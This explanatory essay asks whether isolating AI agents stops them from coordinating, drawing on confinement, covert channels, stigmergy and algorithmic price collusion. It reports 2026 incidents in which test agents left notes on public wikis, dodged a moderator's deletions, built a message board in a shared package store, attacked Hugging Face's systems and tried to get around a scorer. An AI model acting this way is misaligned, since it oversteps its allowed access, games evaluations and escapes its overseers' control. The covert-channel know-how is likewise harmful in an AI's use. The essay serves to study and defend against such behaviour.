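# Can isolating AI systems from one another stop them from coordinating?

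## What isolation removes and what it leaves in place

AI agents are computer systems that choose actions to pursue an objective, often over many steps. Organisations run them in groups, and agents from different organisations interact in the same markets and on the same networks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when agents interact, notes that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

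People who run AI agents sometimes want them to work together, but in some settings the agents must not. Markets, for example, keep prices down only if sellers don't collude. Hammond and colleagues also point out that many proposals for making AI safe have one system test or oversee another, which may fail if the two cooperate. One precaution is to isolate the systems by removing the links over which they could exchange messages. How much this achieves depends on which other routes to coordination stay open. Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem in the early 1970s.

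### Terms

Hammond and colleagues use the word *agent* for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, though they concede that the line is not always clear. A travel assistant that searches for flights, compares them and pays for the cheapest is an agent, but a currency converter that returns one number is not. An agent's *objective* is whatever its makers train or reward it to achieve, or whatever its users instruct it to do. The travel assistant's objective is to get the lowest fare, which may not be what the traveller wants if the cheapest flight has a long stopover.

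*Coordination* means choices that fit together because each depends on the other's choice, or on what the chooser expects the other to choose. Two people coordinate at a narrow doorway when one holds back because the other has started through. *Correlated behaviour* means similar choices that arise from a common cause, without either party responding to the other. Neighbours who follow the same council calendar put their bins out on the same evening, and each would do so even if the other were on holiday. Sociology has long had a similar distinction. Weber, in *The Definitions of Sociology and of Social Action*, called action social in so far as it "takes account of the behaviour of others", and tied this to the meaning a person attaches to the act. For AI systems, it is safer to leave meaning out and ask only whether one system's choice would have changed if the other's choice, or its expectation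 of that choice, had been different.

*Collusion* is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of others, or that goes against the intentions of the people who run them. Drivers who take turns where two lanes merge are coordinating but not colluding, while the only two plumbers in a town would be colluding if they agreed on a higher call-out fee. Hammond and colleagues found no universal definition of the word, though ordinary usage tends to include secrecy and a broken rule. Neither condition applies well to AI, because it can be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what it does. Writers on collusion also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from *tacit* collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues suspect that this distinction may not hold for agents whose communication looks very different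 from ours.

A *direct channel* is a link that someone builds or uses to carry messages from one system to another. If one housemate texts another to buy milk, the text goes over a direct channel. If the second housemate instead finds the empty carton in the fridge, they still buy milk, but without receiving a message. The fridge is a *shared environment*, something both housemates can change and observe.

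*Isolation* is the removal of direct channels between systems by software, network or physical separation. An *air gap* is the physical kind. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface at which two systems have no physical connection and data is transferred only by hand, under human control. The glossary's example is a person carrying a disk from computer A to computer B. An air gap therefore guarantees only that a person handles the transfer, and that person may or may not look at what is on the disk.

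### The paths between two systems

Picture four points joined by arrows, where an arrow means that a change at its tail can alter what happens at its head. Two of the points are systems, A and B. A third, E, is the environment in which both of them work. The fourth, C, is their common origin: whatever shaped both systems before they started, such as a model from which both derive, overlapping training data or identical instructions. One arrow runs straight from A to B. A longer path runs from A to E and on from E to B. From C, one arrow goes to A and another to B. (Arrows also run from B back towards A, and everything below holds for them too.)

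Isolation deletes the arrow from A to B and leaves the rest of the picture as it was.

A can leave a *trace* in E, a change that B later responds to, such as a file in a shared folder or a half-finished entry in a database. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. E can also hold a visible outcome that nobody composed as a message. The standard example is a market price, which every seller's decisions affect and every seller can look up.

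The arrows from C, the common cause, are harder to cut because C influenced A and B before they were isolated. Two friends who agreed last week to meet at the station if their phones ever died can still meet there without calling each other. AI systems can share an origin far more completely than friends can, since operators copy them. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances, and that decisions may become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. C alone produces correlated behaviour. It can also produce coordination if A expects B to reason as A does and chooses accordingly, for instance by picking the option that stands out to both of them, which game theorists call a focal point.

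### The confinement problem

A customer who runs somebody else's program on private data needs a way to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave this problem its name. Confining a program means constraining it so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it.

Lampson lists seven ways a program could leak data, and only one of them uses the computer's facility for messages between programs. The program could keep the data in its own memory until its owner next called it. It could write them to a permanent or temporary file. It could encode them in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. It could also signal through file locks, which stop one program from writing to a file while another reads it. A second program can detect from the lock whether the file is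 open. Finally, the program could vary how much it computes or reads from disk, which changes how fast other programs on the machine run.

Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a program can leak information. The first is storage that one program writes and another reads. The second is what he called a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the program's use. The third is a *covert channel*, which is "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the load on the machine. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but with a suitable encoding it carries information reliably as long as the program has any effect on performance.

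A program that remembers nothing between calls would be confined if it made no calls on any other program, a rule Lampson named *total isolation*. He judged the rule quite impractical because an ordinary program depends on the operating system to read files and, even without making a call, to divide memory and processor time. His alternative was to let a confined program call others, provided they are either confined themselves or trustworthy. The operating system, as the trusted party, then has to block the storage channels and make sure that the customer determines everything that enters the remaining ones. The customer computes the bill from a published specification, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk activity until the load on the system matches what the customer specified.

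Lampson thought blocking covert channels was feasible in principle, though perhaps expensive. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the cheaper alternative of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. But every channel has to be identified before it can be blocked, and he thought a rigorous way of identifying them all was unlikely for a system of even moderate complexity.

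The problem with AI agents differs from Lampson's, mostly in ways that make it harder. Lampson's leaking program has an accomplice who knows where to look. Coordination doesn't require one, because a seller that cuts its price to win customers also informs its rival. Limiting a channel's capacity also helps less with coordination. The limit protects a long confidential file tolerably well, but a system needs only one bit to signal whether it will hold back.

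### Noninterference

A definition that does not depend on a list of channels came nine years later. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, described a computer as a machine with a state. Users issue commands, commands change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any users, and let *w′* be the same sequence after someone has struck out every command that came from A. Write out(B, *w*) for what B sees after *w*. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

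out(B, *w*) = out(B, *w′*).

SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes noninterference as meaning that no action in one domain "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other domain". For example, if A does not interfere with B, then A can create, rewrite and delete a file, and B will be told at every stage that no such file exists. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated when neither the group nor the users outside it interfere with each other, so that no information flows in or out.

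Isolation is complete only if nothing system A does changes anything system B can observe. Any channel from A to B breaks the isolation if its effect shows up somewhere in B's output, whether the channel is a file lock or something nobody has thought of yet.

In defining noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer assumed that everything the system gives its users appears in the output function. They noted that users can presumably also get information outside the system, but did not try to describe that information. Fish stocks and market prices are outside the system. An engineer could prove noninterference for two agents on one server, and the agents would still be able to influence each other through the market where both sell.

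Once the model includes the world where the agents act, systems that do useful work rarely satisfy strict noninterference. A booking agent that reserves a seat removes it from what every other booking agent can find. A coding agent's edits change the program that the next agent reads. These effects are usually what the customer is paying for, so nobody can remove them without giving up the service. The exceptions are narrow jobs, such as checking a proof and returning a verdict to one reader, and even then the reader may act on the verdict in public. The amount of influence varies. One seller among thousands barely moves a price, while each of two sellers moves it a lot. Strict noninterference fails in both markets, but B has much to respond to only in the second.

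Suppose, though, that two systems did pass. The arrows from C would still be there. Put two copies of one model on machines with no connection of any kind, ask each for a number between 1 and 10, and imagine that both answer 7. Strike out everything the first copy did and the second still answers 7. Noninterference holds perfectly and the answers match. In the notation of probability, if *a* and *b* are the two answers and *c* is the common origin, then

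P(*a*, *b* | *c*) = P(*a* | *c*) × P(*b* | *c*),

so for anyone who knows *c* in full, the first answer adds nothing to a prediction of the second. Anyone who knows less about the model will just see two isolated machines that agree.

Security researchers had a good reason to allow such matches. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean imagined a computer with an audit rule that lets a program write data to an ordinary file only after writing it to a confidential log. The log's contents at one moment then predict the file's contents at the next, but the log doesn't influence the file, because both get their content from the same earlier input. McLean concluded that a true breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. That is surely right for secrecy, because nothing confidential has escaped in this example. But if the concern is that two agents will make the same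 harmful choice at the same time, a statistical dependency may be enough.

### Two systems and one resource

A numerical example shows what A and B could gain by coordinating. Suppose A draws *x*₁ units from a resource and B draws *x*₂ units from the same resource. Each unit is worth 12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, which falls as the total drawn rises. A earns *x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) and B earns *x*₂(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

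In a single round with B's amount fixed, A's payoff is (12 − *x*₂)*x*₁ − *x*₁², which rises and then falls as *x*₁ grows. It peaks where its derivative, 12 − *x*₂ − 2*x*₁, equals zero, so A does best with *x*₁ = (12 − *x*₂)/2. Likewise, B does best with *x*₂ = (12 − *x*₁)/2. Both equations hold only at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 4. This is the *Nash equilibrium*, the pair of choices where neither system can gain by changing only its own choice. The yield per unit is 12 − 8 = 4, and each system earns 4 × 4 = 16.

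If one owner runs both systems and cares only about the sum of their payoffs, the joint payoff is *X*(12 − *X*), where *X* is the total amount drawn. It peaks at 36 when *X* = 6. If the two systems share equally, each draws 3 and earns 3 × 6 = 18. Each earns more than at the equilibrium because both draw less.

In a single round, a system whose objective is its own payoff does better by abandoning that restraint. If its partner draws 3, its best choice is to draw 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the partner with 13.5. Letting the systems communicate would not be enough to change this, because a promise to draw 3 doesn't alter these payoffs if nothing enforces it. Repeated play changes the calculation because each system can respond in the next round to what the other did in this one.

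A can respond to B without a channel between them. A knows its own amount and can observe the yield, so it can calculate B's draw as *x*₂ = 12 − *x*₁ − yield. If A draws 3 and finds a yield of 4.5, then B drew 4.5. This information reaches A through E, so the pair fails the test of noninterference: removing B's draw raises the yield that A observes from 4.5 to 9.

The same formulas can describe different resources. Suppose A and B direct two fishing fleets. The amounts are then boats at sea, and 12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is the catch per boat in tonnes, which falls as boats are added because each one leaves fewer fish for the others. Now suppose A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The amounts are then the units each puts on sale, and 12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is the price at which buyers will buy them all. The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and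 what they do pay, which is *X*²/2 for this price rule.

| | Each draws 4 | Each draws 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each system | 16 | 18 |
| Fishery: boats at sea | 8 | 6 |
| Fishery: total catch in tonnes | 32 | 36 |
| Market: units sold | 8 | 6 |
| Market: price | 4 | 6 |
| Market: buyers' gain | 32 | 18 |

When the fleets hold back, six boats land more fish than eight did. The crews of the two idle boats may lose some work, but people who eat fish lose nothing, and most of us would want the fleets to hold back. The sellers, by contrast, gain 4 between them by holding back, while the buyers lose 14. The price of 6 is *supracompetitive*, meaning it is above the one-round equilibrium price.

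Hammond and colleagues classify failures among agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, so the same choice can be a failure in one setting and the desired outcome in another. In the fishery, drawing 4 each is a failure they call conflict, a broad label for outcomes that leave mutual gains unused, explicitly including the depletion of a common natural resource. In the market, drawing 4 each is normal competition, and the failure is drawing 3 each, which they call collusion. The payoffs to A and B are the same in both cases, but the market also has buyers, who appear in neither formula and are worse off when the sellers hold back. Cutting the channel between two systems removes a means of agreeing on 3 in either case, so an operator needs to know who else that agreement would affect before counting its removal as a gain.

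## Coordinating through traces left in shared systems

Termite workers can hardly see, none of them directs the others, and none has a plan, yet together they build nests with pillars, arches and chambers. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé argued that the workers take their cues from the nest itself. He called this *stigmergy*, from the Greek words for mark and work.

A termite worker picks up a pellet of soil, mixes it with saliva and drops it more or less anywhere. A second worker that finds the pellet is more likely to drop its own there than on bare ground. Two pellets attract a third more strongly than one did, so a chance cluster grows into a heap and then a pillar. Where two pillars stand close together, the workers build the tops towards each other until they meet in an arch. Each worker leaves a trace that changes what the next one does, and the next one leaves a trace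 in turn. This works even if the first termite is at the other end of the nest, or dead, by the time the second arrives.

Soil suits this process because termites can shape it, it keeps its shape, and other termites walk past it. In general, agents can coordinate through a medium if they can write to it, what they write persists, and others can find it. A printed encyclopaedia doesn't meet the first condition because its readers can't add to it. A message in the sand doesn't meet the second if the tide soon washes it away, and a note on a locked private disk doesn't meet the third because no one else can find it.

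Shared computer systems usually meet all three conditions, because people buy them for those properties. If an operator removes the direct links between two agents but gives both access to the same database, the path from A through E to B remains open, and the pair fails Goguen and Meseguer's test of noninterference. In three episodes that became public in 2026, AI agents left traces where other agents could find them, once as a by-product of their work and twice on purpose.

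### Searches that became web pages

BrowseComp tests how well an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that agents taking the test were unintentionally leaving a record of their searches online.

This happened because some online shops create a page for every search made on their site, even if no product matches, apparently to attract people who later type the same words into a search engine. The page's address contains the words of the search. When one agent was looking for the first post of an anonymous eighth-grader's blog from October 2006, its description of the post became the address of a permanent page on a shop's site.

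*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's account, compares these pages to the scent trails that ants lay and other ants follow and reinforce. The pages meet the three conditions because a search creates them, the shop keeps them, and search engines list them. They may not contain the answer to a test question, but they can show how an earlier agent broke the question into parts and what it guessed. A later agent with the same question is likely to find them because there are only so many sensible searches to try, so it will probably type similar words.

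The evidence covers only half of Grassé's loop. Agents left traces that other agents could find, but it is unclear whether finding one changed what an agent did next. The commentary acknowledges that Anthropic gave too little detail to show whether agents that found these pages settled on the same searches any faster. In a comment below it, a reader asked what an agent would even do with the knowledge that another had made the same search. Similar searches alone would not show that the pages had any effect, because two agents with the same question will search alike even if neither sees the other's page.

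Unlike test answers that leak into a model's training data, which are a fixed stock, the pages do accumulate, though, because every new run of BrowseComp can add more for the next run to find. Anthropic found that blocking particular web addresses was not enough. The commentary suggests finding out which web services turn searches into pages, and sending agents' searches through a system that doesn't write to the public web.

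### The German wikis

In May and June 2026, some AI agents taking a timed test began leaving notes for other agents on a few small German wikis. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that its operator destroys afterwards, but some agents discovered that the wikis accepted edits from inside it. The test had five or six versions of one question, each asking for a figure from a public statistics website, and agents usually waited between ten minutes and an hour and a half for the next version. An agent that had reached the fourth version wrote down what it had been asked and what it had answered, so that an agent still on the second could prepare.

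Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the episode on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and Willison (2026) wrote about it the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. TechSpot reported that some agents that had fallen behind could answer almost instantly because others had already posted the answers.

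The four researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI based on the names the agents used, their network addresses and the type of traffic. TechSpot noted that nobody had independently confirmed this. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident described below. The dates are also slightly uncertain, because Fortune (2026) reported that agents used one largely dormant programming wiki for roughly two months, while the edits in the published record run from 24 May to 22 June.

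Each agent lost everything it had learned when its sandbox ended, so one group of agents could pass information to the next only through the wiki's pages. Agents edited a typical page for about an hour, but it stayed readable for much longer because the wiki's moderator took a median of about fifteen days to delete a page. According to TechSpot, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. New agents found pages through the wiki's list of recent changes, which shows the latest edits first.

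Within a week of the first report, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding sites other than the German wikis where agents had also gathered.

### How the wiki agents copied one another

The wikis' operator helped the researchers recover every edit, including those on deleted pages. The record therefore shows what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand, information that researchers who study human groups almost never have. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to ask how much of the agents' behaviour was simple copying.

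The full record holds 13,661 agent edits under 3,099 usernames. Many of those usernames belonged to agents that were not taking the test, including 753 that posted links to a government dataset one evening. De Marzo and colleagues kept the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit to a page about a test question. They then tracked three choices that each newcomer made: where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message.

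The wiki had no index, so a newcomer could either start a new page or pick one from the list of recent changes. Most added to an existing page. When writers added to a page they had not written on before, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the list 89 per cent of the time. A page that filled a fifth of those lines received about a fifth of the choices. Popular pages also tend to fill the list, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the effect of visibility from that of popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, a page with ten lines in the list drew about eight times as many newcomers as a page with one. The number of earlier writers made little difference between equally visible pages once there were a few.

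Choosing pages from a list of recent edits is enough to bring many agents to the same page. In a simulation, each agent opened a new page with probability 0.26, the rate observed in the real record, and otherwise picked one of the 100 most recent lines at random. Ten or more names appeared on 8.4 per cent of the simulated pages, compared with 9.7 per cent of the real ones. The simulated agents had no preference for busy pages, but each edit returned a page to the top of the list, where the next agent was more likely to pick it.

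The usernames followed a similar pattern. The agents could choose any name, but of the 4,128 pieces that made up their 1,201 names, only 256 were distinct. The most common were *Open*, *AI*, *Agent* and *Research*. If two in ten of the last thirty names contained *Scout*, about two in ten new agents used it too. The popular pieces changed from day to day, with *Watcher* common on 17 June and *Scout* on 20 June. A simulation in which agents copied each piece from a recent name 93 per cent of the time, and otherwise invented it, produced 252 distinct pieces, close to the actual 256.

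For wording, De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 cases in which two forms competed for the same job. Agents called the fourth round of the test either *R4* or *#4*, for example, and wrote either *CONFIRMED* or *confirmed*. Let *s* be the share of form A among the uses already on the page. The probability that the next agent writes A is then

P(A) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*.

Here *a* is the probability that an agent writes A when the page shows only the rival form, and *b* is the probability that it writes the rival form when the page shows only A. Both measure habits the agent brings to the page. If *a* and *b* were zero, agents would write each form in exact proportion to how often they saw it. If *a* and *b* added up to 1, the page would not affect what they wrote.

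An agent that saw only *#4* still wrote *R4* about 5 per cent of the time, so *a* = 0.05. For terms that the agents coined on the wiki, *a* and *b* add up to 0.09 on average, which suggests *b* = 0.04. If 80 per cent of the labels on a page are *R4*, the next agent writes *R4* with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78 per cent. Habit has more effect on capitalization, since an agent that saw only *confirmed* still wrote *CONFIRMED* 14 per cent of the time.

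The same formula shows how long an early lead lasts. Each new use pulls the page's share of A towards a resting value of *a*/(*a* + *b*), at which the agents reproduce the share they see. When a page holds *n* uses, the next one closes on average a fraction (*a* + *b*)/(*n* + 1) of the remaining gap, which is small to begin with and shrinks as the page fills up. The last column of the table applies this to a page whose first ten uses are all of form A, with *a* and *b* equal, so that the resting value is 50 per cent.

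| Type of wording | Example | *a* + *b*, average | Expected share of A after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coined on the wiki | *R4* or *#4* | 0.09 | 91% |
| Near-synonyms | *relay* or *bridge* | 0.23 | 80% |
| Typographic habits | *CONFIRMED* or *confirmed* | 0.28 | 76% |

Ten early uses therefore still dominate the page after ninety more, especially where the agents had no habit of their own. Copying made the agents more useful to one another, since a newcomer could understand the notes and find the busy pages. But De Marzo and colleagues point out that it also lets whoever writes first steer the rest, without access to the models or their instructions. An outsider would only have to edit the page that the next agents will read, ideally while the wiki is quiet. Human groups copy too, but they usually include someone who remembers how things were done before, whereas every agent on the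 wiki was about an hour old.

The study has limits, some of which De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge. Usernames don't match agents exactly, since some agents renamed themselves and some names were used twice. The record shows what was on the page but not what an agent read. According to the abstract, each model has one free parameter, but the model of wording has two for each of the 17 cases.

A common cause may also explain part of the resemblance. Agents that wrote on the same page often had the same task, and possibly the same instructions, so they might have chosen similar words without looking at each other's. This is a serious worry for names such as *OECD*, which is also the name of a source for some of the questions, but less of a worry for *R4* and *#4*, because neither form follows from the task. When the majority on the page differed from the majority in recent edits elsewhere,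 agents matched the page 72 per cent of the time. This is consistent with copying, but also with agents having been sorted by task.

Nobody has directly tested the claim about steering. De Marzo and colleagues extend it to procedures and claims about the right answer, where steering would be dangerous, but they measured only the choice of pages, names and word forms. Agents may be more careful about copying answers, because a wrong answer could make them fail the test, while writing *R4* instead of *#4* does them no harm.

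### A message board in a package store

A much larger case came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and use a security flaw in a given program. On 8 July some of the agents began to exchange messages, and by 13 July they had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on its investigation on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation the same day.

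According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to isolate them fully from one another. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The agents shared a package store, a service inside OpenAI's network from which they could install software. The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice what others were fetching. The agents also had the same objective, to get a passing score from the test's automatic scorer, and many had tasks that nobody could solve in the way the test intended.

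Agents had already used the store as a message board in the spring. On 8 May, an agent in a training run was stuck on a task that depended on files it could not reach, and it accidentally left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent in a similar position deliberately left a note asking any agent that had a certain file to upload it. From 13 May, OpenAI reports, more agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store, so they did not have to break in. This sequence, from an accidental trace to a deliberate note to a board that others joined, is close to Grassé's loop.

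OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after heavy agent traffic made it fail. The company switched to a fresh copy the next day, which it says erased every message, and it stopped giving new agents the shared credentials. The first ExploitGym agents in the investigators' records started on the evening of 7 July. By the following afternoon, some had found another way to leave messages in the store. That night, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and started what became the main board.

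Erasing the messages had not changed the models. OpenAI notes that the internal model had been in training while the earlier board was in use, so the tendency to look for a board may have survived in the model. The agents may also have come up with the idea independently. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had opened a smaller one about five hours earlier.

Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on the main board within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. (The 1,201 usernames in the wiki study belong to a different population.) One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents posted words such as *HOLD* and *VETO* to avoid spoiling each other's work, but this did not always succeed. One agent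 gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

New habits spread on the board as they had on the wiki. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox there, but no other agent used it. A different agent made one about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. More mailboxes followed, and an agent that had inspected one of them wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

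On 11 July an agent posted a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. About 700 agents took part in total. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason.

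Some of the cooperation went beyond swapping tips. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing and whose results only the other agents could use. It is less certain whether the board helped the agents overall. They had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction.

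A message board is also a direct channel. The package store became a message board only when agents began using it as one, which required no change to the equipment. Unlike Lampson's leaking program, the agents had no accomplice who knew where to look, but they still found one another within hours. An operator who inspected the links between agents and removed those meant for messages would have left the package store in place, because its purpose was to deliver software.

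### Why the agents went looking for help

The tasks on the board were not a random sample of the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22 per cent of the test, yet they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed. The other 700 tasks accounted for the remaining 7 per cent. Dividing each percentage by the number of tasks behind it gives

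(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 0.47 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 47.

A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a task that at least one model had solved.

This very large ratio suggests that agents went looking for others because they were stuck, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Agents that can't solve their task keep working after others have finished, so they have more time to stumble on the board. OpenAI did find that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work. The 93 per cent also describes what the agents talked about, and even agents that had joined for some other reason would mostly ask about the tasks they couldn't do. An experiment would randomly give otherwise identical agents a solvable or unsolvable version of the same task, with the same working time, and count how many in each group tried to reach other agents.

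A task that no model has solved is also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved, perhaps because an agent can sometimes reach the right answer by another route.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other models that drew agents away from their tasks. It also found a cause in training, where its models learn to work with one another through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes that they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. In some training runs, doing so helped the models, which reinforced the habit. In one such run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised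 communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Wijk and colleagues also begin with the impossible tasks, which they think pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, leading them to the package store. They add that OpenAI had launched a very large number of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, which made ambitious joint projects possible.

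The two reports differ more on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents that tried to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. By then the agents had a general way of producing the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI was not running that check. The agents had taken the idea from a published paper about the test, and hundreds of them worked to get around the check they expected.

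To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely and found these two motives hard to tell apart. The difference matters in practice because guarding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them.

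OpenAI's word "rare" is harder to accept. By its own account, agents had been building message boards in the package store since May, and if the researchers are right about the German wikis, agents from the same company were doing something similar there in June. Wijk and colleagues heard from several OpenAI researchers that the models generally tended to set up improvised boards, and they mention reports of such boards in incidents with other companies' agents. A break-in on this scale may well need an unusual combination of circumstances, but agents evidently leave each other notes without one.

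### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but they used free computing credits they value at about $400,000. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their text. They say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had no direct access to the company's systems, so they had to request data. They also could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

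The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

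The numbers of agents and messages are probably accurate, since they come from a large and nearly complete record. The account of motives is less well supported. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's statements are the only source on that.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had an early chance to react. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognize at the time that agents communicating was significant.

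After linking its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, the company shut down ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed the package store from the environment where research agents run. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

The longer-term changes, as they stood on 26 August, mostly concern what agents share. OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, so that a service meant for one purpose doesn't become a way around the barriers. Agents it considers high-risk may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, and can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. These restrictions resemble the rules people use to manage other shared resources,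 but they limit only what agents can reach and set no quotas on use.

OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It is working on rules for when unauthorised coordination between agents must go to senior staff, and plans to train models to be more careful with messages that arrive over unverified channels. It does not list rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, although its own analysis begins with impossible tasks.

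OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both results are OpenAI's own, and it obtained them after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI closed one medium by removing the package store. It could do that because it ran the store, but the wikis belonged to other people. For media it doesn't run, the company can only control what its agents are able to write. Some of its lower-risk agents are still allowed to fetch live web pages, with case-by-case approval. The BrowseComp pages show that an agent can write to some sites just by fetching search results.

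## Coordinating through prices that every system can see

On the package store, an agent had to leave a note before other agents could respond to it. Sellers don't need notes, because they must show buyers a price anyway, and a rival's software can usually read that price too. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that sellers on Amazon can look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query.

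Sellers who wanted to keep prices high could use messages to propose a price and later to check that everyone was charging it. Visible prices serve both purposes. A seller can propose a higher price by charging it for a while, though it loses some sales. If the rival follows, the seller can reward it by keeping its own price high, and if the rival undercuts, the seller can punish it with a price cut. The sellers need no direct channel to do this, and nobody can remove the prices without stopping sales.

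### When restraint pays

In the earlier example of two systems and one resource, each earns 18 a round if both draw 3 and 16 if both draw 4, but a system that draws 4.5 while its partner draws 3 earns 20.25. Suppose the two play repeatedly, with no known last round, and each draws 3 until either system draws a different amount, then draws 4 in every round after that. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

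Whether the rule deters A from drawing 4.5 depends on how much A cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a payoff in the next round counts against one now. If A keeps drawing 3, its payoffs are worth

18 + 18δ + 18δ² + … = 18/(1 − δ).

If A draws 4.5, it earns 20.25 once and then 16 in every later round, which is worth 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

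18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 18 ≥ 20.25 − 4.25δ, so restraint holds if

δ ≥ 2.25/4.25 ≈ 0.53.

A gains 2.25 in the round in which it deviates, and its payoff then falls by 4.25, from 20.25 to 16. The threat is credible because once both systems draw 4, neither can do better by drawing anything else.

Most businesses would pass this test easily. A seller that discounts future money by 10 per cent a year and sets a new price every day has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997.

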